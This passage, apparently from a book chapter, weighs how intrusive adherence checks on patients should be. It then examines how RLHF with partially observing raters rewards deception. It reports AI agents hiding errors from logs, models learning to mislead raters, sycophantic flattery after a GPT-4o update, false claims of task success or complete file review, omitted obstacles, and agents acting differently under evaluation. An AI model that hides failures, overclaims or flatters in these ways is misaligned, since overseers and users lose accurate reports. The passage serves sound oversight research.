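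**Proportion.** The rule for checking can show how much harm a check must prevent. For the detector that is right 80% of the time, with 15% of reports false, it becomes

0.12 × L > C + 0.17 × H,

where L is again the loss from acting on a false report, C the cost of the check and H the harm of a false alarm. Even if C were zero, L would have to be more than 1.4 times H. If a flag leads only to a friendly question, H is small and the detector may be worth using. If it ends someone's treatment, H could be as large as L, and the same detector becomes unacceptable.

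A check should be no more intrusive than necessary. If a clinic can learn what it needs from a refill record, it has no reason to film the patient. A less intrusive check may also work better, as it did when half the patients assigned to in-person observation never completed a week of it.

The person being checked should have the right to see the evidence and explain it to someone who can change the decision. Kathryn could have cleared up the question about the dogs in a minute. In the Swiss transplant study, researchers discovered a broken bottle cap only because a patient insisted that the cap's record was wrong. A second opinion should also draw on different evidence.

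Suppose the health assistant talks to the woman with high blood pressure by voice, and its developer adds software that estimates from her tone whether she has taken her tablets. The software fails every condition if she does not know about it and cannot contest the result. Telling her about it would satisfy only the first condition. Her tone is weak evidence of whether she missed a tablet, and less intrusive checks would provide better evidence.

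Asking permission to look at her pharmacy record is much easier to justify. If she has collected only half of her tablets, the assistant can show her the record and ask whether she gets some elsewhere. If she has collected them all, the assistant still doesn't know whether she takes them.

A urine test would then be reasonable, particularly if her clinic offers one to every patient whose blood pressure stays high on three drugs. A routine offer does not single her out or leave doctors to choose whom to doubt. Falk and Kosfeld's players also minded a limit less when it was part of the rules. The assistant should tell her that the test checks for her prescribed drugs, that some people metabolise them unusually fast, and that a negative result would lead to a conversation about side effects or a simpler prescription. Daily filming or a sensor pill would be hard to justify unless she asked for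 it.

If she declines the test, the assistant should keep helping her. Her doctor may still hesitate to add a fourth drug because the chance that she has missed doses remains about 38%, not to penalize her for refusing. In its note to the doctor, the assistant can write that she reports taking every dose and that nobody has tested for the drugs. It should not write that she "claims" to take them, or that she refused to prove it.

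## Human ratings as reports: training and overseeing AI on feedback

When the woman with high blood pressure finishes using the health assistant, she may press a thumbs-up button. That is also a report, and developers use such reports to train later versions of a model. The usual method is *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two of a model's answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will pick. They then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the reward model, which can grade far more answers than people could read.

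A rating is testimony that an output was good. It usually combines two claims: that the rater liked the output, and that the output was correct or the work got done. She knows better than anyone whether the first is true, but she may have no way of seeing whether the second is. If an agent tells her that it has backed up her files, she sees the message but not the files. This condition, in which a judge sees only part of what happened, is called *partial observability*. Standard RLHF treats every rating as if the rater had seen everything.

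### A rater who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what this kind of training rewards. Their model describes each run of a task, *s*, with four things:

- the *true return* G(s), which is how much the run is really worth to the rater
- the observation O(s), which is the part of the run she sees, such as a log
- her belief B, the probabilities she gives to the various runs that could have produced that log
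- the *observed return* G_obs(s), which is the average true return of those possible runs, weighted by her belief

In symbols, G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), where the sum covers every possible run s′.

The rater compares two runs and usually picks the one that looks better to her. The chance that she prefers run *a* to run *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−β[G_obs(a) − G_obs(b)])),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. If what she sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, then enough comparisons reveal the observed return of every run, apart from a constant that makes no difference to training. Training therefore favours the behaviour with the highest average observed return, and two runs that leave the same log always get the same score.

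In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. The rater reads the log, but the agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages. The agent's reward is 1 for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further penalty, which we can set at 1.

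Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If a log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A log that shows the error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. She therefore prefers the hidden failure to the open one, and with β = 1 she picks it 88% of the time. If she could see everything, she would pick it 27% of the time.

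| What the agent does | True average return | Average return the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's feedback produces an agent that hides its errors, even though she already suspects half of these logs. Hiding errors gets the agent better ratings as long as her suspicion is below 5/(5 + penalty), or 83% here. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on a simulated person's ratings, the agents switched to open logging where the formula predicted.

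Her suspicion may have been accurate when training began, when perhaps half of the silent logs came from agents that had stopped after the drivers. But training changes how the agent behaves, until every silent log comes from a hidden failure and she still assumes that half of them do. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater always knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly from that, which they consider unrealistic.

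### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways training can go wrong by comparing the behaviour it produces with the behaviour that would be best for the rater. Both definitions use the rater's *overestimation error*, the amount by which a run's observed return exceeds its true return, and her *underestimation error*, the amount by which the observed return falls short.

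*Deceptive inflation* means that the average overestimation error and the observed return are both higher. Hiding the CUDA errors fits this definition because it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. The definition covers only the effect on the rater, so an agent can meet it without intending anything.

*Overjustification* means that the average underestimation error is smaller and the true return is lower. The agent corrects the rater's low opinion of its work, but she would have preferred the higher return. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

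A very suspicious rater can cause it. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent ought to stop after installing the drivers. The rater believes that 90% of silent logs hide a failure, so she values a silent log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. She values trying CUDA with open logging more highly, at −2.5 on average. The trained agent will therefore try to install CUDA, because only an attempt with open logging shows her that the agent has hidden nothing. Its true return is −2.5, instead of the 1 it would get by stopping after the drivers.

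Their theorem states that at least one of these failures must occur if three conditions hold. First, the same situation always produces the same observation. Second, training finds a behaviour that has the highest possible observed return but not the highest possible true return. Third, the truly best behaviour used for comparison does not have the highest observed return.

The proof is short. For any behaviour,

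average observed return − average true return = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The trained behaviour has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the truly best behaviour, so the difference between observed and true return is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have risen, underestimation must have fallen, or both. A rise in overestimation with a higher observed return is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation with a lower true return is called overjustification.

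A rater with a partial view can still produce a good agent. In the first example, a rater with 90% suspicion would have produced the honest one. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a rater who averages correctly over her own beliefs. They regard this as an optimistic picture of people and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

A single behaviour can also combine both failures. In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics package. The log shows nothing for NumPy if it installs correctly and an error if it doesn't. Leaving aside the value of Python, a success is worth 5 and a failure is worth −1. Suppose the rater is 90% sure that no error means success. An agent that skips NumPy then gets credit for 4.5, although skipping it is worth 0. An honest attempt that works half the time is worth 2 on average, but the rater values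 it at only 1.75. Training therefore produces an agent that skips NumPy. Similarly, a patient who mentions no missed doses can get credit for taking them all.

If the rater is only 10% sure that silence means success, training instead produces an agent that prints a long log proving that it installed NumPy, even though she finds the log a nuisance.

### When ratings still reveal what the rater wants

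Developers who knew the rater's beliefs could sometimes work backwards from her ratings to the true returns. In the NumPy example, they can infer from her choices that she values the silent log at 4.5 and that stopping after Python adds nothing. If they also know that she is 90% sure silence means success, they can find the value of a success, *v*, by solving 0.9*v* + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, which gives *v* = 5. They can then train the agent on the correct value.

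In the CUDA example, the ratings cannot show how much each kind of success is worth, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The ratings reflect only the average value of the two. Suppose the rater thinks both are equally likely. Her ratings then fit the true value of 10 for each kind of success, but they fit equally well if success is worth −90 with error messages on and 110 with them off, because the average is still 10. An agent trained on the second pair of values would always switch its error messages off. Collecting more ratings would not help, just as an agent could not find out whether a second reservation existed by repeating the same lookups.

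In general, the ratings determine the true return function G up to

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is any change to the returns that meets two conditions. It must come from assigning values to the individual situations the agent passes through, and it must average to zero, under the rater's belief, for every log she could see. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, as in the NumPy example, the ratings settle what she wants. They also prove that small mistakes about her beliefs then lead to only small mistakes about her goals.

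In four small simulated cases, standard training never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory left some ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed the good result to luck. The modified version relied on a complete description of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real rater. Beliefs differ from person to person, and people do not assign a probability to every possible state of a computer.

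### Models that learned to mislead raters

An older experiment seemed to show this happening with real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which. The 35 people who judged the answers had the story and three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

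| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The specificity of the raters' approval, in the sense used for patients' reports, fell from 59% to 35% in the first row. The raters spent as long on the later answers and slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. After training, the model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented or selected quotations. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

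Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later re-examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. They found from the code that the reward model for the story task never received the story. The model in training received only the opening of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to find the answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

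Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with the full stories and a newer model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but still did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the other changes may have been enough to prevent the fall. They did not repeat the tests with people.

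The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters. They do show that when training rewards plausibility without access to the facts, people with a few minutes per answer can approve more wrong answers afterward. That fits Lang and colleagues' analysis, since a reward model without access to the story is an extreme case of a judge with partial information. The repeat also suggests giving the judge and the model the information they need before trying anything more elaborate.

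Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in a real product. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

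The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI wrote in a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who presses thumbs-up can tell whether the reply pleased her but not whether its advice will turn out well, so her rating may accurately report her reaction and still contain little information about how good the advice is.

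The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who liked it, and the results of its standard tests were generally good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users' feedback was positive. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was not an independent check on a model that OpenAI had trained partly on users' approval, just as asking a patient again about a forgotten dose adds no new evidence. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company has not published how much of the change came from the ratings.

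### False reports of success

When a rater can't see an agent's work, she often relies on the agent's own account of it. If that account is false, her rating passes the error on. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measured how often this account is false when an agent fails. The study used 9,876 published runs of τ²-Bench's simulated customer-service tasks, by models from eight families. Advani classed a run as a *false success* if it ended in the wrong final state but the agent's last message claimed to have completed the task.

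| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False success, as a share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failure | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Unclear | 17% | 24% | 18% |

Advani's introduction gives a range of 44–52% for airline and retail, slightly wider than these counts support. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

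False successes made up about 10% of all runs in the airline and retail tasks and 0.4% in telecom. The low telecom figure is encouraging because the simulated user in those tasks can look at the phone. If the agent wrongly says that mobile data is working again, the user can correct it. In the airline and retail tasks, the customer sees only what the agent writes. The user's check may also turn some false successes into real ones, since an agent that hears about the problem can try again.

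Other differences between repairing a phone and changing a booking could produce the same gap. An agent that can't repair a phone has an obvious honest way to finish, by transferring the customer to a human. The labels also depend on wording, because Advani's software searched the last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been refunded", which suit a refund better than a phone repair. An agent that issued the wrong refund and truthfully reported it could also count as a false success. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them, and even if every unclear telecom case were a false success, the share would reach only 21%. So the wording probably does not explain the whole gap, but the type of task might.

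Only 15 telecom runs were false successes, all in a single subject area, and Advani presents the difference as an observation, not proof of cause. A better test would keep the tasks the same and change only what the customer can see, for example by letting half the simulated airline customers open their booking.

Giving the transcript to a second AI system did not solve the problem. Advani asked five older models to judge whether the agent had finished its task. The best scored 0.64 on the measure where guessing scores 0.5, which is about how well the combined behavioural measures identified non-users in VOICE. Telling the judges exactly what the task required did not help. Like human readers, they tended to believe a confident closing message.

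A simple classifier based on word patterns did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If operators reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. But when Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20–25% of verdicts changed. Developers who trained an agent to avoid this classifier's flags might therefore mostly teach it to change its wording.

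Newer agents also misreport how much work they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not read every file, although all the files would have fitted in its memory. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

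False claims and omissions in reports need to be counted separately. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but said nothing about the gap in 66%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 59% and zero. A test for false claims alone would have made Grok-4.6 seem much more reliable than it was. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed deliberately planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

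*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which OpenAI published in November, reports a related problem. The two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A user who doesn't hear about the missing file will probably rate the result too highly, much like the rater who read the silent log. But ratings may not have caused the problem, since a model could also learn to leave out obstacles from the examples it imitates or from automatic rewards for finished work.

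### Correcting ratings with a verified subsample

The VOICE researchers compared women's reports with drug levels in a random subsample. Operators can similarly take a random sample of rated outputs, establish by other means whether each one was good, and use the results to correct the remaining ratings.

The check has to use evidence that the original rater did not have. A second person who reads the same summary will tend to make the same mistake, and Dawid and Skene's method cannot detect mistakes that raters share. For a coding agent, the new evidence might be a full set of tests and the complete record of its commands. For a backup, it would be a trial restore.

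Suppose an operator has ratings for 10,000 tasks. For half of them, the rater could see the finished result, and for the other half, the agent worked in the background and described what it had done. From each half, the operator checks 200 randomly chosen approvals and 50 randomly chosen rejections.

| | Rater saw the result | Agent worked in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
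| Share that raters approved | 70% | 80% |
| Checked approvals that had succeeded | 190 of 200 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Checked rejections that had succeeded | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Corrected success rate | 69.5% | 52% |

The corrected rate adds the successes among approved tasks to those among rejected ones:

success rate = approved share × success among approvals + rejected share × success among rejections.

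For the background work, this is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.52. The 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 58% for the background work and about 66% to 73% for the visible work. The agent did considerably worse when it worked in the background, although the raw ratings suggested that it did better.

The operator needs to estimate the errors separately for each setting. Pooling the two samples would show that 77.5% of approvals and 15% of rejections were successes. Applying those figures to both halves gives estimated success rates of 59% for the visible work and 65% for the background work, which is still the wrong order.

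Developers could also use these estimates to correct training. Instead of counting every approval as 1 and every rejection as 0, they could count an approval as 0.95 and a rejection as 0.10 when the rater saw the result, and an approval as 0.60 and a rejection as 0.20 when she did not. An agent would then earn an average of 0.695 for visible work and 0.52 for background work, so it would no longer gain by moving its work out of sight. Lang and colleagues mention a related proposal by Mallen and Belrose to mix a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

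The correction does not identify which background approvals are wrong, so training will still favour whatever persuades the rater on those tasks. A sample of this size will also usually miss rare disasters. If one task in 1,000 ends in serious damage, there is a 78% chance that 250 random checks will miss every case. Operators still need to check dangerous actions individually, before the agent takes them.

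### How raters differ from patients

Raters go wrong mainly because of what they cannot see, whereas patients often misreport because they have forgotten or expect disapproval. Reassuring raters that honest answers are welcome, or rewording the question, will therefore help much less than it might help a patient. Test results, a complete log and enough time to read it would help more. Raters remain the best source on their own likes and dislikes, so test results are no reason to discount a user's report that they found an answer rude.

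The more serious difference from the tablet case is that the AI system being judged can influence the evidence. A system trained on approval can become better at obtaining approval for failed work, so the error rate that operators measured last month may already be out of date. Suppose that further training raises approval of the background work from 80% to 90% while the true success rate stays at 52%. The old correction would estimate the success rate at 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 56%, which is four points too high. Operators therefore have to draw a new sample after each round of training. A falling success rate among approvals would warn them that the ratings are becoming less reliable.

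An agent may be more careful on runs that look like tests, just as a patient who skips tablets may take one on the morning of a blood test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. Operators should therefore wait until the agent has finished its ordinary runs before choosing which to check, so that it can't tell from the task whether a run will be checked.

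Checking an agent is also easier to justify than checking a patient, because nobody has to film a kitchen or wear a sensor, and an agent does not lose medical care if the check wrongly accuses it. The main privacy risk is to the users whose files and conversations appear in the records. Operators can also decide whether the agent writes those records. In Lang and colleagues' example, hiding an error improved the agent's rating only because the agent's own command determined what reached the log. If the operator's software had recorded every error before the agent could discard it, the rater would have seen how bad the failure was.
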